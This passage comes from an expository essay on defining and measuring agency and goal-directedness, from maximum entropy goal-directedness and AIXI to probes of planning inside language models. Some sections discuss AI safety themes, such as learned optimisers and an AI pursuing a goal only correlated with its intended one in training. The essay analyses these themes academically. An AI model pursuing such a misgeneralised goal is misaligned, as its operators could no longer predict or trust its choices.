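A rock that slides across a frozen pond towards a red balloon gets the same numbers as the triangle, so by this method the rock is probably an agent. Watching for longer strengthens this mistaken conclusion. After n squares the agent reading is (n + 2)(n + 3)/24 times as probable as the alternative, and after 100 squares the probability of agency is 0.998.

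The mistake comes from the weights. The device family has to learn from scratch which way the rock goes, though anyone who has seen ice expects a sliding rock to keep going the same way. If we give a tenth of the device family's weight to the rule "keep going the same way", the probability of agency falls to 0.18 after ten squares and about 0.02 after 100. If we instead keep the original families but start by assuming that only one sliding object in a hundred is an agent, the probability is 0.06 after ten squares. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on these starting assumptions, and call their definition of agency relative to the observer. But this means that a figure such as 0.87 is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which devices were on the list.

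They also describe a version without hand-picked lists, in which every computable rule is a candidate device and its weight halves with each extra bit in its description. One of these devices is a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device by adding the fixed length of that program, so the agent reading's advantage, measured in bits, can never exceed that length. To weaken this effect, they suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But the time agents spend planning is not penalised, so everything may then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, but give no reason why doubling is the right correction.

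### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. MEG does not use a family of devices for comparison.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or its right and moves either towards it or away from it. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. This function alone isn't enough to predict the mouse's behaviour, because a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. They therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each one pick the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate.

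The measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a. We want the probabilities that make it as large as possible, given that they add up to 1 and yield a certain expected utility. With a multiplier β for the utility condition and μ for the other, setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(a) − 1 + βU(a) − μ = 0,

so p(a) is proportional to e^(βU(a)). The number β says how strongly utility affects choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes.

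To get the score, we choose the β that predicts the actual behaviour best, take the average log-probability it gives to the mouse's actions, and subtract the average log-probability of a blind guess:

MEG = max over β of E[log p(a)] − log(1/number of actions).

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The formula for p(a) gives the same probability when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a blind guess between the two actions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the full 0.69, and one that chooses between the actions with equal probability scores 0. The scale is far from linear, so a mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

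MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has several desirable properties. Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because only relative differences in utility are meaningful. If β were fixed at 1, a perfect mouse would look more goal-directed with utilities of +2 and −2 than with +1 and −1. Because MEG uses the best β, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the predictions the same.

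The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, because all its policies then have the same expected utility and the goal predicts its behaviour no better than a uniformly random guess. For example, a rock scores zero for the goal of making it rain, however reliably it stays put.

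If an action affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose each possible state of affairs tomorrow is given a utility equal to the expected utility of the week that follows from it. Maximising tomorrow's utility is then the same as maximising next week's, so an observer can find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week. But the observer can't tell from the score whether the system wants something for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

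When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. They tested this in a 4-by-10 grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. They used a small neural network as the adjustable utility function. When they made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four, an optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. But the best score for any goal the network could represent stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the stated one described its behaviour better.

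### How the scores can mislead

The maximum score grows with every decision. A thermostat that checks the room once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, each worth up to 0.69 nats. If every reading has one right response, its score for the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees can reach about 998 nats a day. A chess program that has about 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns can score at most 40 × ln 30, or 136 nats, in a game. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for goal-directed behaviour, which explains how the thermostat can score higher. A day of readings leaves no doubt that the thermostat's behaviour depends on temperature, but doesn't make it seven times as much of an agent as the chess program.

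Dividing by the number of decisions gives at most 0.69 for the thermostat and 3.4 for the chess program. This puts the chess program back above the thermostat, as usual, but only because it has more options. If we divide by the maximum possible score instead, a perfect thermostat and a perfect chess program both get 1. Neither correction measures the range and responsiveness that put a person above a thermostat in Dennett's account.

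A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. This makes some sense, because a pupil who gets every question wrong in a long true-or-false test must know the answers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity. The score in *Agents and Devices* has the same property when there are only two actions, because an error rate of 1 then predicts constant failure perfectly. Anyone using either score to judge whether a machine is doing what its owner wants would also need to check whether it is pursuing the goal or avoiding it.

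Both measures also fail to separate skill from effort. A beginner who desperately wants to win at chess may play no better than a bored expert. The formulas allow for only certain kinds of mistakes. *Agents and Devices* treats all wrong moves as equally likely, while MEG assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A beginner's mistakes fit neither pattern, since a beginner may play simple exchanges perfectly but still lose a queen by overlooking a bishop at the far end of the board.

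The kind of mistake can greatly affect the score. In the cliff grid, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the official goal, but a policy that made a wrong or random move about one time in ten scored only 2.4. This is probably because these moves are just as common at the edge of the cliff, where MEG's model predicts that an agent that cares about falling will be careful. A later measure by Everitt and colleagues first estimates a system's capability, then compares its behaviour with the best that this capability allows.

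Finally, the observer has to supply the candidate goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids that it could see in full. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer whose only candidate goal was "reach the goal square" would count these moves as random errors. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. Both routes are optimal, so a score for reaching the goal square wouldn't reveal this preference.

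A list of candidate goals can also include too much. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, as in Shah's construction. They avoid this by excluding goals about a system's own actions. For the same reason, it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. For the firm's paper-buying agent, the candidate goals should concern the price and stock of paper. If the agent also takes other orders, the goals should take into account the instruction it received, because otherwise an agent that buys paper on Monday and ink on Tuesday looks aimless.

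Even this measure can give a rock a positive score. If we model the rock as choosing between moving left, moving right and staying, it always stays, so it scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats for the goal of remaining where it is. The score is zero only if we model the rock as having a single option, since ln 1 = 0. That is obviously the right model, but we have to know that before we calculate the score.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

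Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this sort that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They concede in a footnote that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but object that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but not a problem for MEG, because no behaviour in that grid is goal-directed towards the cheese at all. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how one formalises the case. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, both actions have the same utility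 and the score is again zero.

They make a stronger point when they ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. If the observed behaviour is the same under two descriptions of the goal, no score based on that behaviour can separate them. An experimenter can test some descriptions, though never all of them, by changing the world, for example by swapping the cheese for another food. Kenton and colleagues made this kind of change to the ice and the location of the cheese.

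A different problem arises when two mice compete for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from it, the other might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse needs a model of the second, which may itself have a model of the first. Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods for solving such problems need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer of a chess program can avoid this by treating the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, but then can't distinguish the opponent's traps from its blunders.

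Rajcic and Søgaard say that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model an observer uses, which seems right. The score is then relative to that model, as velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but it is not subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if people state the assumptions openly and use the measures in suitable settings.

A more serious limit applies even to a perfectly rational agent whose goal we know. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises expected utility, that observers can see the utility it gets, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where observers watch it. They then ask what observers can predict about its choices in a new setting.

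In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. It then gets patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. On A, 20% of the original patients would have that level and do well, and on B, 40% would. For the remaining 60%, who had a different blood pressure, the data don't show what would happen at the new level. In the new setting, A might therefore work for 20% to 80% of patients, and B for 40% to 100%.

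The AI's picture of the world could contain any figures in those ranges. It will prescribe B if it expects A to help 20% of patients and B to help 80%, but it will prescribe A if it expects A to help 80% and B to help 40%. Both pictures fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers can't predict which treatment it will choose. In general, they can rule out a choice only when its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. This is more likely when the new conditions were common in the old data. If 90% of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, only 10% of the outcomes would be uncertain.

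Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observers know something has changed but have no idea how, they can't rule out any choice, whatever the data. The AI may also have learned a goal that was only correlated with the patients' recovery during training. If observers know how closely the two goals agree, they can still work out a range, though a wider one, but otherwise they have no basis for predicting the AI's choices in a new setting.

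These are worst cases, because they count every picture of the world that fits the data, including far-fetched ones. Someone who expects the AI's picture to be simple can often make a better guess, but guaranteeing that a system won't take a dangerous action requires considering the worst case. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range, which is a good reason to test it outside its normal conditions. A related limit of MEG is that it describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the grid.

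Because behaviour alone often doesn't settle which goal a system has, some researchers also look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers on one of two tasks, and a second program, given only their raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. Raw weights are hard to interpret, however. Arghal and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity while it was working and recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An observer with such a map can sometimes tell that an agent is heading the wrong way because it has misjudged where the goal is, which its moves alone wouldn't show.

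## Ranking systems by how they choose

Two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a child who watches a weaverbird build its nest and then builds an identical one, weaving the same pieces of grass in the same order. The bird relies on narrow inborn routines, each containing only the information its job requires. The child knows that she is making a nest and can improvise when something goes wrong.

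Unusual conditions expose this kind of difference. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and when an experimenter played recordings of it, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud, which a person building a dam would not have done.

The bird and the child get the same score if we judge only the finished nest or the steps that led to it. We can instead rank systems by the process that produces their behaviour, such as fixed reactions, learning or planning.

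### Four ladders

The oldest of these rankings, from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), sorts behaviour by a series of yes-or-no distinctions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, but a clock's isn't, because its hands aren't heading for any particular position. Purposeful behaviour uses feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't use feedback, because it is too fast to correct. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal will be. An amoeba only follows its target, while a cat runs towards the place the mouse is about to reach. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, but someone throwing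 a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored internal structure, so strictly speaking they classified behaviour too. But feedback and prediction are ways of arriving at an action, and the later rankings build on both. Their distinction between active and passive behaviour is less useful. It classes a soaring bird as passive because the air supplies the energy, even if the bird is soaring towards its prey.

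Dennett's ladder, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, has trial and error on every floor. The floors differ in where the trials take place:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour. Evolution tries out whole organisms, and the bad designs die.
- Skinnerian creatures try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads first, using stored information about the world, and discard the worst before acting.
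- Gregorian creatures also think with tools that others have made, above all words, so they don't have to discover everything for themselves.

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello divides the line of descent that led to humans into four stages: goal-directed agency (the first vertebrates), intentional agency (the first mammals), rational agency (the first apes) and shared agency (the first humans). Animals at every stage pursue goals, decide how best to reach them and monitor their progress. Mammals add an executive tier that supervises behaviour and can hold back a tempting but unsuitable response. Great apes add a second tier that supervises decisions. Humans add joint goals, which *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes as goals that several individuals share while regulating one another's behaviour.

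*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews some of the best evidence for the apes' second tier, which comes from experiments with hidden food. Chimpanzees and orangutans that saw an experimenter put food into one of two tubes chose that tube almost at once. If they hadn't seen it, they bent down and looked inside before choosing. They seemed to know what information they lacked and whether it was worth getting, rather than just following the rule "search when you haven't seen any food". In later experiments, apes didn't look if they had heard the food rattle in a tube or had already found the other tube empty, and they looked more often when the reward was large.

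The fourth ladder ranks algorithms, in animals or machines, and has six levels. A system at level 1 does what worked for its ancestors. At level 2 it does what worked for itself, at level 3 what worked for others like it, and at level 4 what worked when it imagined the results. At level 5 it also learns from experience how to think, for example how many options to consider and how long to spend on each. At level 6 it can pick up a way of thinking from others, or adopt one after imagining how it would turn out. Thinking at the higher levels takes more computation, so even a system capable of level 6 will do most things at a lower level, as people do when they brush their teeth without planning how.

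### Do the rungs come in a fixed order?

Learning from others comes before planning on the six-level ladder but after it in Dennett's tower. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a reason for this disagreement in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018). He compared Dennett's tower with a survey of which invertebrates can learn what, and found that only the tower's lower floors form a neat sequence.

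Godfrey-Smith adds a level between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures for animals that learn which events go together but not which actions bring rewards. Such an animal could learn to expect food whenever a lever goes down and still have no reason to press it. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn such associations. In the survey, every animal that learned from rewards could also learn associations, but many could learn only associations, so in this case learning from rewards does seem to build on learning associations.

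Above that level, the tower splits into separate skills. Bees can learn an abstract rule such as "choose the larger one" and apply it to objects of new sizes. A different skill is to see the wind shake fruit from a tree and realise that one could shake the branch oneself. In an experiment that tested this kind of skill, two-year-old children succeeded and New Caledonian crows didn't. Social learning is another skill, and it is more widespread than planning, so neither has to come first.

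Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, counting any creature that uses information to filter its actions before trying them. That would include fish and any animal that can learn an association. The stricter test requires something inside the creature to assess the consequences of an action before the creature takes it. People meet this test, but it is unclear whether any other animal does.

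Tomasello's stages form a single sequence, without branching, because they trace one lineage. They describe the history of human agency well, but it is doubtful that they can rank anything outside that lineage, including bees and computers. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* also objects that the stages start too late, since many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways, and that the boundaries between stages are hard to draw.

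With those cautions, the five cases fit the ladders roughly as follows.

| | 1943 classes | Dennett's tower | Tomasello's stages | Six levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Passive | None | None | None |
| Thermostat | Feedback, not predictive | Darwinian | Below the first | 1 |
| Chess program | Predictive | Popperian | Intentional | 4 or 5 |
| Language-model agent | Predictive | Gregorian | Rational, but unreliably | 5, perhaps 6 |
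| Person | Predictive, to a high order | Gregorian | Shared | 6 at times |

Like a Darwinian creature, the thermostat never changes its own rule, though that rule came from designers rather than evolution. It falls below Tomasello's first stage because it has no decision to make about how to warm the room.

The chess program fits less well. It tests moves internally, as a Popperian creature does, but many chess programs learn nothing from the games they play, so they have the ability that defines the third floor without the one that defines the second. Some search for longer when the move they rate best keeps changing, which is a small step towards supervising their own decisions, an ability that Tomasello reserves for apes.

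MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian, because the models learn much from human writing during training and can learn more from a user's prompt. But a Gregorian creature should also be able to test options before acting, and a system could learn from text without being able to do that. A model that writes out a plan, finds a flaw in it and starts again seems to be testing options. It is harder to tell whether models also do this without writing anything down.

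### Internal search as a definition

Planning is the step that matters most for predicting what a system will do in a new situation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by this step, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents.

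A traditional chess program has an explicit objective and searches for moves that achieve it. It generates sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions with a formula and plays the move that leads to the best score. A programmer could point to the lines of code that do each job. A thermostat also has an explicit objective, the temperature set on its dial, but it doesn't search, since it has only one response to a cold room.

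The definition also separates systems that search from systems that a search has produced. Evolution produced the weaverbird's routines through a search, by selection among many birds, but a bird can follow those routines without searching. Training a neural network is also a search for a network that scores well, and the resulting network may or may not search itself.

One objection to the definition is that, read strictly, it might exclude people, who are the best planners we know of. Nobody knows what a brain represents explicitly. No one has found a formula in a person's neurons for how much they value a holiday, and a person's aims seem to be spread over their habits, moods, memories and what they would say if asked.

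It also includes gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each of a network's weights would reduce the network's errors, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. This is a search with an explicit objective, but gradient descent hardly seems to be an agent, because it has no model of the world and never evaluates a sequence of actions.

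We could exclude gradient descent by requiring the system to search over the consequences of its own actions, which is close to Godfrey-Smith's test for a Popperian creature. We could include people by replacing "explicitly represents" with the causal condition that something inside the system, however scattered, determines what the search is for, and that changing it would redirect the search. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring formula, the program searches for losing moves. The same experiment is much harder to do on a brain or a neural network, but it at least has a clear meaning.

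### The same moves from a table

Suppose someone runs a strong chess program on every possible position, records the move it chooses each time, and then replaces the program with this lookup table. No computer could store the whole table, but chess programs do use smaller ones that cover every position with seven pieces or fewer.

The table makes exactly the same moves as the program, so any measure based only on those moves gives both the same score. Ranking them by process puts them far apart, because the program searches, while the table matches each position to a stored answer, as a thermostat matches a temperature to "on" or "off".

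Anyone who assumes that the table "wants" to win will predict its moves in the next game as well as they predict the searching program's. The difference between the two matters if the aim of the game changes so that the checkmated player wins. A programmer can then adapt the searching program by reversing its scoring formula, but would have to replace nearly every entry in the table.

A defender of behavioural measures could reply that play under the new rules is also behaviour, so a longer test would tell the two apart. That would work for this table but not for a bigger one that also covered the new rules, and for any finite test there is some table big enough to pass. Their size rules out such tables in practice. A system that copes with a huge variety of situations and fits inside a real machine must be working out at least some of its answers.

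Somebody did the search when they compiled the table's entries, so a frame that includes that person contains an optimiser, just as a frame that includes the thermostat's designers contains something that adapts.

AlphaGo's policy network is a more realistic hard case. Its code contains no search, but it isn't a lookup table, because it plays well in positions that have never come up before. The network may still search, since training could have built a search into its weights. Bush and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in planning component, but it formed plans in its internal activity, and altering those plans changed its moves.

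### A map and a plan inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied both behaviour and process in their experiment with GPT-OSS-20B. They used square grids 7 to 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from open floor to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They gave the model the whole grid as text and asked it for the shortest route to the goal, one move at a time. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

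The model's move accuracy fell as the task got harder, from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 67% in the mazes. This decline could just as easily reflect limited ability as weak pursuit of the goal. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, swapping their rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the layout rather than relying on a habit such as preferring to move right.

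When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up useless keys in 17% of runs on grids without a door, and putting a key on one of two equally short routes lowered its success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. The beavers at the loudspeaker made a similar mistake by responding to a cue that is usually worth responding to.

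The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input and try to recover some piece of information from it. Here, the probes predicted what was in each square of the grid. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The recovered map often marked several squares around the goal as the goal and showed walls poorly, but its best estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

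If the model acts on this map, some of its wrong moves should be correct on the map. On average, 58% were. This is suggestive, but the figure was only 37% in the mazes, where a wrong move can go in just three directions, so chance alone could account for much of the agreement. Across all moves, the real grid explained the model's choices slightly better than the recovered map did (87% against 83%). Part of the problem may be that the researchers had to reduce a blurred position to a single square.

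A second probe tested for plans. It had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. The probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had done any reasoning, and 66.5% afterwards. Longer plans were easier to recover before the reasoning than after it. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat that, because routes often run straight for several squares. The map also became harder to recover after the reasoning. The model may start with a broad picture of the grid and then focus on the next step.

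That narrow focus hurt GPT-OSS-20B when Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid. The model returned to areas it had already explored and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and it almost never mentioned its past moves in its written reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, made the same mistakes. Apes that check a tube only when they need to are better at supervising their own decisions than either model was, though newer models may have caught up.

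### What a probe can and can't show

A successful probe shows that a small classifier can extract some information from a model's activity, but not that the model uses that information. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it does by moving the goal or the model's starting position, then copying internal activity from a run on the changed grid into a run on the original. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together always did, but that is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses its map.

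Finding a map in a model also doesn't show what the model's goal is. A model instructed to avoid the goal square would still have to represent the square's location, and a probe might recover the same map from it. A failed probe is even weaker evidence. If the researchers had tried only the linear probe, they might have concluded that the model had almost no map.

Evidence of a goal has to come from changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence of this kind for planning in verse. They found "rabbit" active in Claude before it wrote the line ending in that word. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put "green" in its place, Claude wrote a line that led up to "green". The target determined the words leading up to it, as the causal condition for an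 optimiser requires, although this target lasted for only one line. Dong and colleagues (2025) found plans on a slightly larger scale, using probes that could predict features of a whole response, such as its length, before the model had written any of it.

A similar experiment on the firm's paper-buying agent would change its aim from the lowest price to the fastest delivery, and check whether its choice of suppliers, its comparisons and its final order all changed to match. Anyone with access to the agent's memory file can change the aim in a minute if it is stored there, but if it is in the network's weights, the experimenter has to find it first.

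## Why no real system can weigh every possible future

Planning puts a system near the top of most of these ladders, and an expected-utility maximiser would plan perfectly. Before each action, it would consider every plan open to it and everything that could happen under each one, and assign a probability and a utility to every outcome. No physical system can do this except in very small problems.

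### How fast plans multiply

Suppose an agent has ten options at each step. It then has 100 possible plans of two steps, 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps and 10⁵⁰ plans of 50 steps. A computer that evaluated 10¹⁸ plans a second would finish the 20-step plans in 100 seconds. The 50-step plans would take it 10³² seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁴ years, which is more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe.

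Better hardware hardly helps, because a computer a million times faster could look only six steps further ahead in the same time. Hardware also has physical limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a maximum speed of computation and a minimum energy needed to erase information.

These figures apply only if the agent knows what each action will do. If every action has two possible outcomes, 20 steps can unfold in 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) ways, and the 100-second calculation takes about three years.

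Claude Shannon made a similar estimate for chess in 1950. One move by each side allows roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so there are about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. The same computer would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to go through them.

Some shortcuts never change which move comes out best. If a player has already found a good move and sees that another move loses the queen to one reply, the player can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this pruning cuts the number of games to its square root, 10⁶⁰, which would still take about 3 × 10³⁴ years to study.

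Chess programs therefore also take shortcuts that aren't safe. They stop after a certain number of moves and estimate who is ahead, so a good sacrifice can look like a blunder if it pays off one move after the search stops. Another unsafe shortcut is abstraction, treating many situations as one. The firm's paper-buying agent might compare "order now" with "order next month" and never consider ordering on Friday, when the price will drop. Such shortcuts often lead to very good plans, but they can't guarantee the best one. The best plan may be among those the shortcut skipped, and checking them would take all the work the shortcut saved.

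### A perfect agent for every computable world

With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by working through every game. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that problems such as driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still seem difficult. Nobody can write out the rules of babysitting in advance, so a perfect agent would also have to learn how its world works.

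Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent in 2000 and called it AIXI. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It isn't told which world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It starts by giving simpler worlds more weight, halving a world's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the worlds that made that observation likely. It then looks ahead through every sequence of actions and observations, averages the rewards across worlds by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there are strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent.

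Shane Legg and Hutter built a scale from the same idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent's policy and the sum covers every computable world μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that world, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the world's shortest description. A world with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximise this sum.

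Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this scale because chess is just one fairly complicated world and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and repeats that action nine times out of ten. The simple program scores higher because many worlds have patterns it can exploit.

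Even AIXI, which has the highest average score over all worlds, would do badly in some of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. After 12 notes, the intelligent choice is to say yes again. But this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th note, so a player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might do better.

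Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every world. Finding a world's shortest description would mean running all the shorter programs to see what they do. Some of them never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every program that runs for ever.

We can't calculate π exactly, but we can approximate it as closely as we like. Leike and Hutter considered a weaker condition, under which a program may keep revising its answer as long as it eventually settles on the right one. They proved that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it for an endless future, fails even this condition. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and a program could take for ever to establish this because further calculation might always reveal a tiny difference. If the agent may take any action within a small margin of the best, and uses a slightly different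 formula for future reward, a program can eventually settle on an acceptable action, but there is no way to tell whether it has run for long enough.

Planning can be extremely hard even for an agent that knows the rules of its world. If the agent can see everything relevant, it only has to find one best action for each state of the world, which it can do by working backwards. But a card player can't see the other hands, and the firm's agent can't see how much paper a supplier has left. The best action then depends on everything the agent has observed so far. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of observations after 20 steps.

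Leike and Hutter cite proofs that no program can solve every planning problem of this kind when the future is endless. When the future is limited, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists expect it to take impractically long in the worst case. This is true even if the agent's actions only gather information.

### A scale with a rock near the top

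The Legg-Hutter measure has another problem, which unlimited computing power wouldn't solve. The length of a world's description depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs descriptions as programs, just as a program's length depends on its language. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes for a system that only makes predictions, but it can permanently worsen the results of a system that acts.

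Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this by constructing a machine that favours one policy, such as doing nothing. The machine gives a short description to a world that seems normal while the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. Suppose this world has 100 times the weight of all the ordinary worlds together. An AIXI that uses this machine then expects a reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.01, if it acts. If it expects 0.3 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. Even if it is in an ordinary world, it will never find out, because both kinds of world look the same until AIXI acts.

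With a suitable machine of this kind, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a rock would rank almost at the top of the scale. An AIXI built on a machine that favours a bad enough policy would score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposed test is that a natural machine needs only a short translator to run programs written for an ordinary machine. The machine in the example above would pass, since its translator takes about seven bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The score depends on the machine, much as the probability of agency in *Agents and Devices* depends on the list of devices.

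Another solution is to make the agent explore, so that it eventually tests the threat. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any starting prejudice must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The measure also doesn't depend on how a system chooses its actions. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, everything after the first 100 steps makes up 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the total. A lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first 100 steps would therefore score almost as high as AIXI, though nobody could compile such a table.

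### Small worlds and the agents inside them

People make decisions by ignoring most of the world. Savage, who derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences in 1954, acknowledged that nobody could apply his theory to a whole life. Taken literally, it would require a person to choose at the outset a single plan covering every situation that could ever arise. Savage therefore applied it to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that keep only the distinctions that seem to matter for the decision.

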